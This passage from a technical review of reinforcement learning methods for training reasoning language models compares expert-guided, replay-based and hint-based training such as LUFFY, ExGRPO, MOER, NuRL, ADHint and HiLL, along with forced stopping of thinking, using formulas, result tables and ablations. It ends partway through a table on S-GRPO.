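$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.1},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{0.1}{(x+0.1)^2},\qquad \text{gradient weight}=A\,x\,f'(x)=A\,\frac{0.1\,x}{(x+0.1)^2}$$

For an advantage of 1, the weights are:

| Policy's probability for the expert token | Plain ratio | Shaped ratio | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 1 |
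| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

Shaping raises the weight of tokens with probabilities below about 0.22 and lowers it for the rest. Tokens at 0.01 and 0.9 get nearly equal weights. The weight is largest at 0.1, so LUFFY concentrates on steps that are unlikely under the model but not extremely unlikely. Shaping also reduces the pressure towards a single choice. In the example with two starts, the shaped objective is highest when the policy starts by factoring 56% of the time, close to the expert's 60%.

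Yan and colleagues prove that the version without shaping converges. Over K updates, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most a constant times √(w̄/(w̲K)), where w̲ and w̄ are the smallest and largest importance weights. This guarantees that the gradient becomes small at some point, but not that the resulting policy is good. The proof also requires a lower limit on the weights, which the practical method does not enforce. If the weights range from 0.0001 to 1, the bound is a hundred times larger than with equal weights.

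### How well LUFFY worked

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Imitation of the expert | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
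| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics and 0.5 points higher in other subjects than reinforcement learning on the same problems. Yan and colleagues highlight larger gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points, but those are over published models trained on different data. Outside mathematics, LUFFY has a clearer advantage over methods with a separate imitation loss, which lost ten points or more. LUFFY also took about 40% less computing time than imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

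Expert solutions helped most where the model could not start learning on its own. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

In the ablations, adding an expert solution with the plain ratio gave a mathematics average of 44.4%, below the 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised the average to 47.8%, and removing the clipping limit raised it to 50.1%. That limit affects only the model's own tokens. Clipping would not change an expert token's gradient anyway, because the token's ratio never exceeds 1 and, since the dataset contains only correct solutions, its advantage is never negative. Without an expert solution in the group, shaping lowered the average from 45.5% to 42.0%, and removing the limit instead lowered it to 44.9%.

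### Replaying the model's own successes

The added solution can also come from an older version of the same model, whose probabilities are available, instead of from an expert. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores the model's correct rollouts during training and later adds one of them to a group with seven new rollouts. Such groups make up half of each batch. It drops a problem from the store once every new rollout solves it. If a problem has several stored solutions, it picks the one with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose tokens the current model is most certain about. In a preliminary study, reasoning that a judge model rated correct tended to have lower entropy than reasoning it rated flawed.

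Their theorem states that exact weighting makes replay unbiased:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{past}}}\big[W(o)\,g(o)\big]=\sum_o \pi_{\text{past}}(o)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_{\text{past}}(o)}\,g(o)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g(o)\big]$$

Here o is a complete solution, π_past is the model that wrote it, W(o) is the product of the solution's token ratios, and g(o) is its contribution to the gradient. The probabilities under π_past cancel, leaving the average of g(o) over solutions written by the current policy. This holds even though the advantage depends on the other seven rollouts, because the proof treats them as fixed. The result requires π_past to give nonzero probability to every solution the current policy could write, a condition that the paper states in reverse.

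The method does not meet these conditions. Its objective uses a separate ratio for each token instead of the product of the ratios. It also replays only the most confident successes, whereas the theorem assumes a random draw from the old policy. The exact product would be hard to use anyway. Zhan and colleagues bound the variance using the largest possible product, which is about 21,000 for a 1,000-token solution if each ratio can be as high as 1.01.

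ExGRPO also uses LUFFY's shaping function, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge adds bias. Suppose the old policy chose between two steps with equal probability, while the current policy takes the first 80% of the time. The correct weights are 1.6 and 0.4. After shaping, the gradient weights are 0.055 and 0.16, so the step that has become less likely gets almost three times the weight of the other.

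On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ExGRPO averaged 48.3% in mathematics, compared with 45.3% for reinforcement learning without replay. LUFFY averaged 50.1%, higher than ExGRPO, as one might expect because its solutions came from a stronger model. When training continued from a LUFFY model, ExGRPO raised the average to 51.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 48.7%.

Removing the shaping function cut ExGRPO's average to 41.2%, while removing the ratio correction cut it only to 47.1%. The bias was therefore worth accepting. Shaping may help mainly because it weakens the replay, since a replayed token with a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.083, a twelfth of an ordinary token's. A small constant weight might have the same effect, but Zhan and colleagues did not test one.

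The smaller differences in these ablations may be noise. ExGRPO favours problems of medium difficulty by weighting them with a bell curve centred on a 50% success rate. With the standard width, problems with one success in eight get 93% of the weight of those with four. A wider curve raises this only to 97%, yet the average fell by about two points. Removing both selection rules also lowered the average by about two points.

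### Unlimited ratios and text after a prefix

Removing the clipping limit helped in Yan and colleagues' ablation, but it also makes training fragile. When Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran LUFFY in *MOER*, training became unstable late in the run with two gradient steps per batch and collapsed midway with four. They argue that without a limit, the ratios of tokens whose probabilities have drifted can become very large and produce unbounded gradients. This is plausible, but they do not plot the gradients. Restoring the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 made the model's outputs too uniform, so they raised the upper limit to 1.24.

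The final scores hide much of the instability because Zhong and colleagues evaluate the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, for example, LUFFY collapsed midway through training but still scored 44.8%, against 45.9% for MOER. On Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, LUFFY scored 60.7% on one general test but only 2.7% and 1.0% on two multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 25% on those two, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read.

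In MOER, the model continues from the opening of an expert solution. This opening shrinks during training from all of the expert's reasoning to 10% of it. If a continuation fails, MOER replaces it with the full expert solution, so every guided solution in the group is correct. Without this replacement, training collapsed and the best checkpoint scored 46.2% in mathematics, compared with 49.1% for the full method.

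Some earlier methods treat the continuation as on-policy because the current model wrote it. Zhong and colleagues object that the expert's opening leads the model to states it would rarely reach from the plain prompt. Keeping only correct continuations biases the sample further. The continuation, like the expert's opening, is therefore off-policy for the plain prompt. Tian and colleagues describe this mismatch with their prefix occupancy ratio. It matters for MOER, which puts guided solutions and plain rollouts in the same group. PrefixRL avoids the mismatch by treating the opening as part of the question.

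MOER's remedy is to train on the continuation with the same cautious loss as on the expert's opening:

$$L=0.2\,A\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\max(\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta),\,0.1)}$$

The operator sg treats its contents as a constant when computing the gradient. With an advantage of 1, the gradient weight is 0.2 for tokens with probabilities above 0.1. Below 0.1, the weight is proportional to the probability, falling to 0.02 at a probability of 0.01. LUFFY gives a token with that probability a weight of 0.083, so MOER trains less strongly on unfamiliar steps. The loss limits the damage from leaving out the occupancy factor but does not restore it.

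The argument is sound, but the experiments give it little support. Treating continuations as off-policy raised the average score only from 48.9% to 49.1% in mathematics and from 58.7% to 59.0% in other subjects. More clearly, it stopped answers from growing excessively long late in training. In mathematics, MOER scored 49.1% against 48.4% for the rerun of LUFFY. This 0.7-point lead is smaller than the 1.7 points by which the rerun fell short of Yan and colleagues' original result. MOER's lead was larger on programming problems, at 38.3% against 33.8%.

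### Clipping the important words

Clipping can also prevent a model from learning the expert's reasoning. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about videos, with one solution by a stronger model in each group of six. Its baseline divides the current policy's probability for each expert token by the older policy's probability, whereas LUFFY divides by 1. This is false self-attribution, because it treats the expert's tokens as if the older policy had generated them. Each expert token starts with a ratio of 1, and clipping soon stops the update on tokens that the older policy gave low probability.

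On Qwen3-VL-4B, the expert solutions lowered average accuracy on five video benchmarks from 55.9% to 39.5%, below the untrained model's 48.3%. Of the clipped tokens, 71.8% were words that Lee and colleagues class as important, such as nouns from the question. In one example, the answer was that a robot's identity had been exposed, and clipping removed the word "robot" from the update. The update then reinforces the right answer without teaching the model the observation that supports it.

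To test whether clipping caused the damage, they removed the limit from different sets of tokens and measured average accuracy on three of the benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert solution, normal clipping | 35.9% |
| Expert solution, no clipping | 40.8% |
| Expert solution, no clipping on randomly chosen tokens | 48.4% |
| Expert solution, no clipping on important tokens | 52.0% |
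| GRPO without expert solutions | 56.0% |
| Expert solution rewritten in the model's style | 58.2% |

The variants in the third and fourth rows exempt the same number of tokens from clipping, so the 3.6-point difference between them is the best measure of how much the important words matter. Exempting random tokens gave most of the improvement. Even the best variant scored below GRPO without expert solutions, so clipping explains only part of the harm from adding them.

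The last row is Lee and colleagues' method, Echo-GRPO. Before training, the student model rewrites each expert solution in its own words. At every step, the method computes the student's next-token probabilities twice, once with the expert solution in context and once with only the question. It takes the five most likely tokens with the expert solution, multiplies each one's two probabilities together, and samples the next token in proportion to these products. Suppose the expert wrote "school of fish". With the expert solution, the student might give "school" a probability of 0.6 and "several" 0.2. Without it, the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.05. The products are 0.0006 and 0.01, so the rewritten solution will probably contain "several fish".

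Most of the benefit comes from rewriting itself. Asking the student to rephrase the solution gave 56.9%, and a paraphrase by a different model gave 52.7%. The two-part procedure scored 1.3 points higher than asking the student to rephrase, but used about seventeen times as much compute per token. Rewriting raised LUFFY's five-benchmark average only from 51.9% to 52.2%, perhaps because LUFFY does not clip expert tokens. The approach also worked on text. Qwen3-4B solved 37 of 90 competition mathematics problems after Echo-GRPO and 30 after ordinary GRPO.

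### Expert solutions for computer-use agents

The mismatch is greater for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The strongest systems often divide the work between a planner and other components, and some of their actions are unavailable to a single model. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BEPA. GPT-4o condenses each expert recording into a plan, and the model being trained attempts the task with the plan in view. Of 115 recordings, 88 led to a successful attempt, and these attempts form the initial store.

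During training, the model makes eight attempts without the plan. If all eight fail, the procedure replaces one with the stored success for that task. Whenever the model succeeds unaided, a new success replaces the stored one, so the stored examples are updated as the model improves. The importance ratio is computed without the plan, so for the initial examples it is the uncorrected ratio.

The results below are for OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 computer tasks:

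| Training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All tasks | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.87% | 55.12% | 5.74% |
| GRPO | 23.60% | 58.02% | 5.32% |
| LUFFY | 24.11% | 65.44% | 2.16% |
| Reformatted expert recording, only if all attempts fail | 23.91% | 66.50% | 1.29% |
| BEPA | 32.13% | 73.23% | 10.30% |

The method in the fourth row also waits until every attempt fails, so waiting does not explain why BEPA works. Both methods that used reformatted expert recordings improved performance on the training tasks but worsened it on the held-out ones. BEPA improved performance on both sets of tasks, which suggests that whether the model could have produced the example itself matters more than waiting. Using plan-guided successes without updating the store gave 27.30% overall, and updating the store without plan-guided successes gave 29.74%, so both parts contributed.

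The held-out scores look low because neither the expert nor the starting model had solved most of these tasks. Only 30 of the 241 were known to be solvable, and BEPA's score corresponds to about 25 tasks.

### Signs of failure during training

Training can push entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token, too low or too high. It fell too fast when Yan and colleagues used the plain ratio, and when Zhan and colleagues replayed successes without shaping. It rose sharply when LUFFY took four gradient steps per batch, and when MOER ran without replacing failed continuations. Low entropy alone is weak evidence of a problem, since it also fell almost to zero within about 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Normal entropy doesn't rule out a problem either, since LUFFY kept it close to the level of ordinary GRPO in Wang and colleagues'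 experiments while performance on held-out tasks fell.

An increase in clipping can be a sign of a growing mismatch. In a larger run by Lee and colleagues, the share of samples affected by clipping rose from 11.2% in the first 100 steps to 44.6% between steps 300 and 400 when the group contained unedited expert solutions. With rewritten solutions, the share averaged 7.9%, about the same as in ordinary GRPO. LUFFY has no clipping, so developers would have to watch the gradients instead, since sudden spikes preceded the collapse that Setlur and colleagues saw when they trained directly on stored solutions.

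A model can also copy the expert's writing style without learning to reason as well as the expert. Yan and colleagues compared outputs with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Imitation scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and ordinary reinforcement learning 8.8. By this measure, LUFFY is much closer to full imitation than to ordinary reinforcement learning, although they describe its imitation as selective. When they added an imitation loss to reinforcement learning, the model's answers became even longer than the expert's.

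Reading a model's outputs can reveal copying that its scores don't show. Lee and colleagues trained one model on unedited expert solutions. When asked about two people in a video, it weighed the options and wrote "Wait", but it described nothing that happened in the video and chose the wrong answer. Replaying a model's own successful solutions can also spread bad habits. Zhan and colleagues found models inserting invalid code blocks into mathematics solutions, and traced this to high-entropy successes stored for replay.

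## Deciding when to help, how much to reveal and which rollouts to compare

*A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes hints as a way to rebuild a rollout group so that its scores differ again. This is easy, because a long enough hint makes almost any problem solvable, but it is harder to choose help that leaves the model better at solving problems without help. *AutoScaffold* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on fixed pipelines, each built around one kind of task.

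### Waiting for failure or fading the help out

NuRL, the method in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a hint only when all its unaided attempts at a problem fail. Before training, the model receives the correct answer to each problem, writes an explanation of why it is right and condenses that explanation into a general hint. During training, it first makes eight attempts without the hint. If all eight fail, it makes eight more, seven with the hint and one without. NuRL begins only after ordinary GRPO has stopped improving the model.

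An ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested both decisions. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Start of hints | Problems that get hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | None | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Beginning of training | All | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| Beginning of training | Only after eight failures | 56.1% | 27.6% |
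| After GRPO levels off | All | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| After GRPO levels off | Only after eight failures | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Giving hints on every problem lowered MATH-500 scores by more than three points no matter when the hints began, which agrees with the large loss that Nath and colleagues found from constant hints. Triggering hints on failure was not enough on its own to beat GRPO. Eight failures on a problem early in training may only mean that the model needs more practice, but after GRPO levels off, more practice is unlikely to solve such a problem.

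NuRL's average score over six benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than GRPO's on three models, although GRPO had 16 rollouts per problem from the start. Chen and colleagues also claim that hints raise the limit of what a model can solve. With NuRL, the model answered 69.7% of GPQA questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with about 64% with GRPO. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would almost certainly get every question right at least once in that many attempts, and the increase may only reflect more varied answers.

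The alternative is to help from the beginning and gradually withdraw the help. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a very large model from Baidu, adds the opening of a stored chain of thought to the problem and shortens it as training proceeds:

$$p_{\text{hint}}=p_{\text{initial}}\cdot\exp(-\gamma\,t\,s)$$

Here p_hint is the fraction of the thinking that the model sees, t is the training step, γ sets the speed of decay, and s is the model's success score on that problem before reinforcement learning. The report also calls p_hint a probability, but defines it as a fraction. Suppose p_initial is 0.5 and γ is 0.01. At step 200, the model sees 18% of the thinking for a problem with a score of 0.5, and 41% for one with a score of 0.1. For the hardest problems, those with a score of 0, the exponent stays at zero, so the model sees half of the thinking throughout training.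 Because s is fixed at the start, the schedule also doesn't adjust to what the model learns during training. The report's detailed analyses concern other design choices, so it is hard to tell what this schedule contributed.

Other methods adjust hints to the model's current performance. Liao and colleagues strengthen hints in steps, but only for problems the model still never solves. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the revealed share of the solution to the model's success on each problem. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) reveal a share of an expert solution equal to 20% times the model's current failure rate, plus some noise. If half of the unaided attempts fail, the model receives about a tenth of the solution. When they replaced this rule with a schedule that depended only on time, average accuracy over eight sampled answers fell from 59.2% to 57.3% on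 six image-reasoning benchmarks. The model's choice of tokens also became much more random late in training, as the hints shrank.

*Teach to Learn* (2026) keeps the hints but reduces their weight in the update. The weight depends on the share of problems where every attempt fails, divided by that share plus the share with mixed results. This ratio is 0.67 when 60% of problems fail completely and 30% are mixed, and 0.25 when those shares are 20% and 60%. The method then rescales the ratio and raises it to a power. This design was motivated by results on Qwen3-8B, where giving several hints per failed problem made unaided accuracy rise faster at first and then decline, while a single hint gave slower but lasting improvement. This is good evidence that the best amount of help falls during training. The finished method beat its strongest rivals by 1.0 to 4.3 points on three models, but it also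 trains the model to write hints, so reducing the hints' weight accounts for only part of that gain.

### Cues, facts and partial solutions

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of help in otherwise similar runs. An abstract cue worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of the correct answer, and the answer itself. When given the answer, the model learned to repeat it without reasoning. Revealing less also worked better in ADHint's tests with solution openings. Accuracy was highest when the model saw at most 20% of the solution, and a maximum of 60% did no better than plain GRPO.

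*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also argues for general strategies over partial solutions. Its method, HINT, offers a strategy when all unaided attempts at a problem fail, then computes the update on the question without the strategy. It also gives less weight to groups in which many tokens have importance ratios far from 1 or ratios that vary widely. HINT solved 66.4% of the 134 problems at the hardest level of MATH-500, 11 more problems than either GRPO or BREAD, which both solved 58.2%. BREAD supplies expert openings, but it also computes its update with the opening in view, so comparing it with HINT does not isolate the effect of abstract help. The four-way comparison in NuRL isolates that effect better.

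Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowRL*, look for the smallest set of mathematical principles that is enough to solve each problem. They have DeepSeek-R1 solve the problem, list the principles that the solution needs and check that none of them gives the solution away. Giving a 1.5B model all the listed principles, about six per problem, raised its average on eight benchmarks only from 60.5% to 61.0%. Giving it 2.6 carefully selected principles per problem raised the average to 63.9%, while a similar number chosen at random raised it to 61.2%.

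Selection is difficult because the facts interact. For the divisor problem, the list might contain "factor the number into primes" and "a divisor is a choice of exponent for each prime". Either might be enough to suggest the method, so only removing both would do harm. Yu and colleagues found that removing several apparently unhelpful facts together gave worse results than removing them individually, typically in 40% to 60% of cases. Their procedure first removes each fact in turn and measures the model's accuracy. It permanently drops the facts whose removal helps most, then tries every combination of the others that seemed dispensable. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the benefit, though probably not by much, since a second evaluation of the selected facts gave 63.6%.

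The table compares the three methods that focus on what the help contains, including HiLL, by Xia and colleagues. The tests differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. All scores are averages on mathematics problems given without hints.

| Method and model | Before training | Reinforcement learning without hints | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.4% | 39.9% | 42.9% |
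| KnowRL, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 60.5% | 68.6% (JustRL, a separate project) | 70.1% |
| HiLL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 44.2% |

In each row, most of the improvement over the starting model also appears without hints. In HINT, the strategies alone gave 42.1%, so the special weighting added less than a point. KnowRL has no matched run without hints, which makes its 1.5-point lead the least certain of the three.

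### Training a hint writer on what would survive without the hint

Xia and colleagues train their hint writer to favour successes that the model could plausibly have produced without the hint. They measure this with hint reliance, which compares the probability of an answer τ to question q with and without the hint h:

$$\rho(\tau)=\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,h)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q)$$

Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. Averaging reliance over the correct hinted answers gives

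$$\bar\rho=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_h^{\text{correct}}\,\|\,P^{\text{correct}}\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\bar\rho}$$

The first term measures how much more often the model succeeds with the hint. The second measures how far the hint shifts the model towards different correct answers. The second term cannot be negative, which gives the bound. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 1, it must succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. With an average reliance of 5, the bound drops to 0.3%.

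The bound is correct, but it describes the model before the update and does not prove that the update will help. If the guaranteed success rate is 18%, the model already solves the problem fairly often. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, any hint that raises the rate to 50% must have a reliance of at least log 500, or about 6.2. Reliance can therefore be low only when the hint makes a modest difference, so a penalty on reliance partly penalises hints for raising the success rate.

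In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the answer, so the bound no longer applies directly to the quantity it uses. The hint writer's reward is

$$R=\big[1-\hat p_h^{\,8}-(1-\hat p_h)^8\big]\cdot\exp\!\big(-\max(\hat\rho,0)/0.3\big)$$

The first factor is the probability that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures, given the measured success rate. The second factor falls as reliance per token, ρ̂, rises. Suppose one hint gives four successes in eight attempts with a reliance of 0.15, and another gives one success in eight with a reliance of 0.03. Their rewards are 0.60 and 0.59, because the second hint's lower reliance nearly offsets its lower success rate.

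For each problem that the model fails eight times, the hint writer proposes four hints, and the model makes eight attempts with each. The hint writer then trains with GRPO on the four hints' rewards, with a fixed penalty for hints that leak the answer. The model trains on the attempts made with the best hint, and that hint stays in the prompt during the update. The extra attempts make a training step 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as in GRPO.

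The best test of the reliance penalty is a version of HiLL that drops it and rewards only mixed groups. This version averaged 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1.5 points below the full method, and 23.7% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the full method averaged 24.6%. Reliance rose steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it. Xia and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the benchmarks, so the smaller difference, on Llama, could be partly luck.

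With the penalty, hints became shorter and contained less algebra. For a problem about the path traced by an intersection point, the full method produced an 18-word hint that suggested using a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the coordinates and equations. The model succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one. But the penalty does not reliably keep answers out of the hints. One hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual guidance describes the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid as "just above 25", when the correct length is exactly 25.

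### One comparison group or two

Suppose four unaided attempts fail and three of four hinted attempts succeed. Pooling all eight gives an average score of 0.375, so every unaided attempt gets a negative advantage. If the hinted and unaided attempts are grouped separately, only the hinted ones produce an update, because the unaided ones all score the same.

| Attempts | Advantage in one pooled group | Advantage in separate groups | Advantage in ADHint |
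|---|---|---|---|
| Four unaided failures | −0.77 each | 0 | 0 |
| Three hinted successes | +1.29 each | +0.58 each | +0.65 each |
| One hinted failure | −0.77 | −1.73 | −1.55 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that pooling hinted and unaided attempts rewards the model for completing someone else's solution. Hinted attempts succeed more often and are usually longer, so they supply most of the positive updates. With no unaided success to reinforce, training makes all the unaided attempts less likely, including any correct steps. In their experiment with pooling, the average score of hinted attempts kept rising while that of unaided attempts collapsed. NuRL's mixture of seven hinted attempts and one unaided attempt can be even more lopsided. If only the unaided attempt fails, its advantage is −2.65 and each hinted attempt's is +0.38, so the advantages differ only between attempts with and without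 a hint.

ADHint pools the attempts and then adjusts each advantage:

$$\tilde A_i=\left(\frac{m}{m_k}\right)^{s_i}A_i$$

Here m is the average score of all eight attempts, m_k is the average for attempts of the same kind (hinted or unaided), and s_i is +1 for positive advantages and −1 for the rest. In the example, m is 0.375 and the hinted average is 0.75. Hinted successes therefore keep half their advantage, the hinted failure counts double, and the unaided failures drop out because their average is zero. If an unaided attempt succeeds, the formula gives it extra weight.

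The result is close to using separate groups. A failure's pooled advantage is −m divided by the standard deviation, and the adjustment replaces m with m_k, the average for its own kind of attempt. However, the adjusted advantages no longer sum to zero. Here they sum to +0.39, which slightly favours the hinted attempts overall.

In the ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the adjustment raised average accuracy over eight sampled answers from 57.7% to 59.2%, and accuracy with the single most likely answer from 57.7% to 58.6%. The pooled version still beat GRPO, which scored 57.2% and 56.5%. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in unaided reasoning, unless the pooled score comes from an earlier checkpoint. ADHint also trains on the hint's own tokens, but gives less weight to those with unusually high or low entropy. This step mattered more than the adjustment, as the average over eight answers fell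 to 55.9% without it. Zhang and colleagues did not test plain separate groups, which might work just as well as their formula.

### When a gap means dependence

A model is becoming dependent on help if its accuracy with hints keeps rising while its accuracy without them stalls or falls. Training reward can hide this because it includes rewards from hinted attempts. In HINT's experiments, the training reward of a model given partial solutions rose rapidly while its accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed.

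In *Teach to Learn*, the gradients from hinted and unaided attempts were often nearly at right angles, so improving one kind of attempt did little for the other. This is another possible sign, but it is weak evidence by itself because noisy gradients from two batches of the same task can also be nearly at right angles in a model with billions of parameters.

A widening gap between hinted and unhinted accuracy is a warning sign that the model depends on hints, but it isn't proof, as KnowRL's results show. The last column gives the net share of unaided failures that the selected facts eliminated.

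| Problems and model | Without hints | With hints | Gap in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, before training | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11.1 | 14% |
| Training problems, after training | 64.3% | 77.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| Benchmarks, before training | 60.5% | 63.6% | 3.2 | 8% |
| Benchmarks, after training | 70.1% | 74.2% | 4.1 | 14% |

The gap widened in both cases, and the model became much better at using the facts. But it also improved without hints, by 42 points on the training problems and almost 10 on the benchmarks.

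The gap is also easy to mismeasure during training. If only failed problems receive hints, the hinted problems become harder as the model improves, so their average score can fall even if the model is using hints better than before. Testing each checkpoint on the same problems, with and without a fixed set of hints, avoids this bias.

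## Forcing the model to stop or continue thinking during training

Unlike hints and partial solutions, a forced stop or continuation gives the model no information about the problem and only changes how long it thinks. Many reasoning models write their thinking, then an end marker, then an answer for the user, so a procedure can control when the thinking stops by inserting or blocking the marker.

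### Budget forcing after training

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced budget forcing in *s1* (January 2025) as a way to control how long a trained model thinks. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and forced tokens only when the finished model answered test questions. Budget forcing shortens the thinking by inserting the end marker at a token limit, and prolongs it by replacing the end marker with "Wait" when the model is about to write it. In the divisor problem, a model that has written 720 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and reached 24 might multiply the factors after "Wait", get 360 and correct the exponent.

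Forcing the model to continue thinking raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, which amounts to two more of the 30 problems. Forcing it to continue more often helped little more, and eventually the model got stuck repeating itself.

### How models react to a stop they did not train for

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested forced stops on openly available models, including Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small. They let each model finish thinking, then cut its thinking at points from 10% to 90% of the full length, inserted the end marker and had the model answer. Later cuts generally gave higher accuracy.

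When thinking was cut off early on hard problems, however, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Forcing the opening of a formatted final answer as well shortened the responses to mathematics problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming problems, because the models continued reasoning in code comments. Plots of accuracy against thinking tokens leave out the reasoning in the answer, so they can understate the computation a model uses.

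A request to hurry caused a different failure. On hard problems, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes stopped thinking within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, although they could have continued. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count it whenever a model stops thinking after using less than 1% of its remaining context. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for up to 80% of the drop.

Shorter reasoning did not solve leakage or panic. Wu and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, a prompting method that keeps each reasoning step very brief, on Qwen3-8B, interrupting the model 30% of the way through its thinking. After a forced stop, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When the model was asked to hurry on AIME, the panic rate was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest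 training on simulated interruptions, with penalties for leakage and panic, but do not test this.

### Training with a fixed thinking limit

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, trained models with forced stops, but only at a fixed limit. If a single limit covers the whole response, the model may use it all on thinking and never answer, so Elastic Reasoning gives the thinking and the answer 1,000 tokens each. If the model is still thinking after 1,000 tokens, the procedure inserts the end-of-thinking marker. The model then answers, and GRPO scores the result as usual.

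They trained a 1.5B mathematics model this way for 200 steps. To find out whether the thinking or the answer had improved, they had the original model write the thinking and the trained model write the answer, then swapped the roles. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 at different thinking limits, with 1,000 tokens for the answer.

| Thinking by | Answer by | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
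|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained | Original | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Original | Trained | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

At the tightest limits, most of the gain came from the answer. The model may have learned to draw better conclusions from unfinished thinking, or to finish its reasoning in the answer, which is leakage that the reward encourages. On AIME, the answers became slightly longer as the thinking limit shrank, which fits the second explanation. The 1,000-token allowance at least caps how much reasoning can leak.

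When nothing forced it to stop, the model also used about a third fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than the original model, but its accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.0%. A 14B programming model kept its accuracy without forcing, scoring 58.4% on LiveCodeBench against 58.1% before training, and used 37% fewer tokens. With 1,000 tokens each for thinking and the answer, it scored 37.3%, while the original scored below 10% with any budget under 4,000 tokens.

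Xu and colleagues do not specify whether the forced end marker receives gradient. Their formula uses the log-probability of the whole rollout under the policy and the two limits together. Taken literally, this gives the forced marker a probability of 1 whatever the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero, as with a mask. If the code instead uses the model's own probability for the marker, the result is false self-attribution, with the marker weighted by the rollout's advantage. This might do little harm here, because the marker follows different thinking in each rollout. The model would learn to stop after thinking that led to correct answers and to continue after thinking that led to wrong ones.

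### Cutting one line of thought at several points

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) compares answers the model gives after different amounts of thinking. The model writes one complete solution, and the method cuts its thinking at eight random points. At each cut, it inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering." and the end-of-thinking marker, and the model answers from there. The earliest correct answer earns a reward of 1, the next correct one 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. Wrong answers earn 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average.

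Suppose there are only four cuts in a solution to the divisor problem:

| Thinking stops at | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
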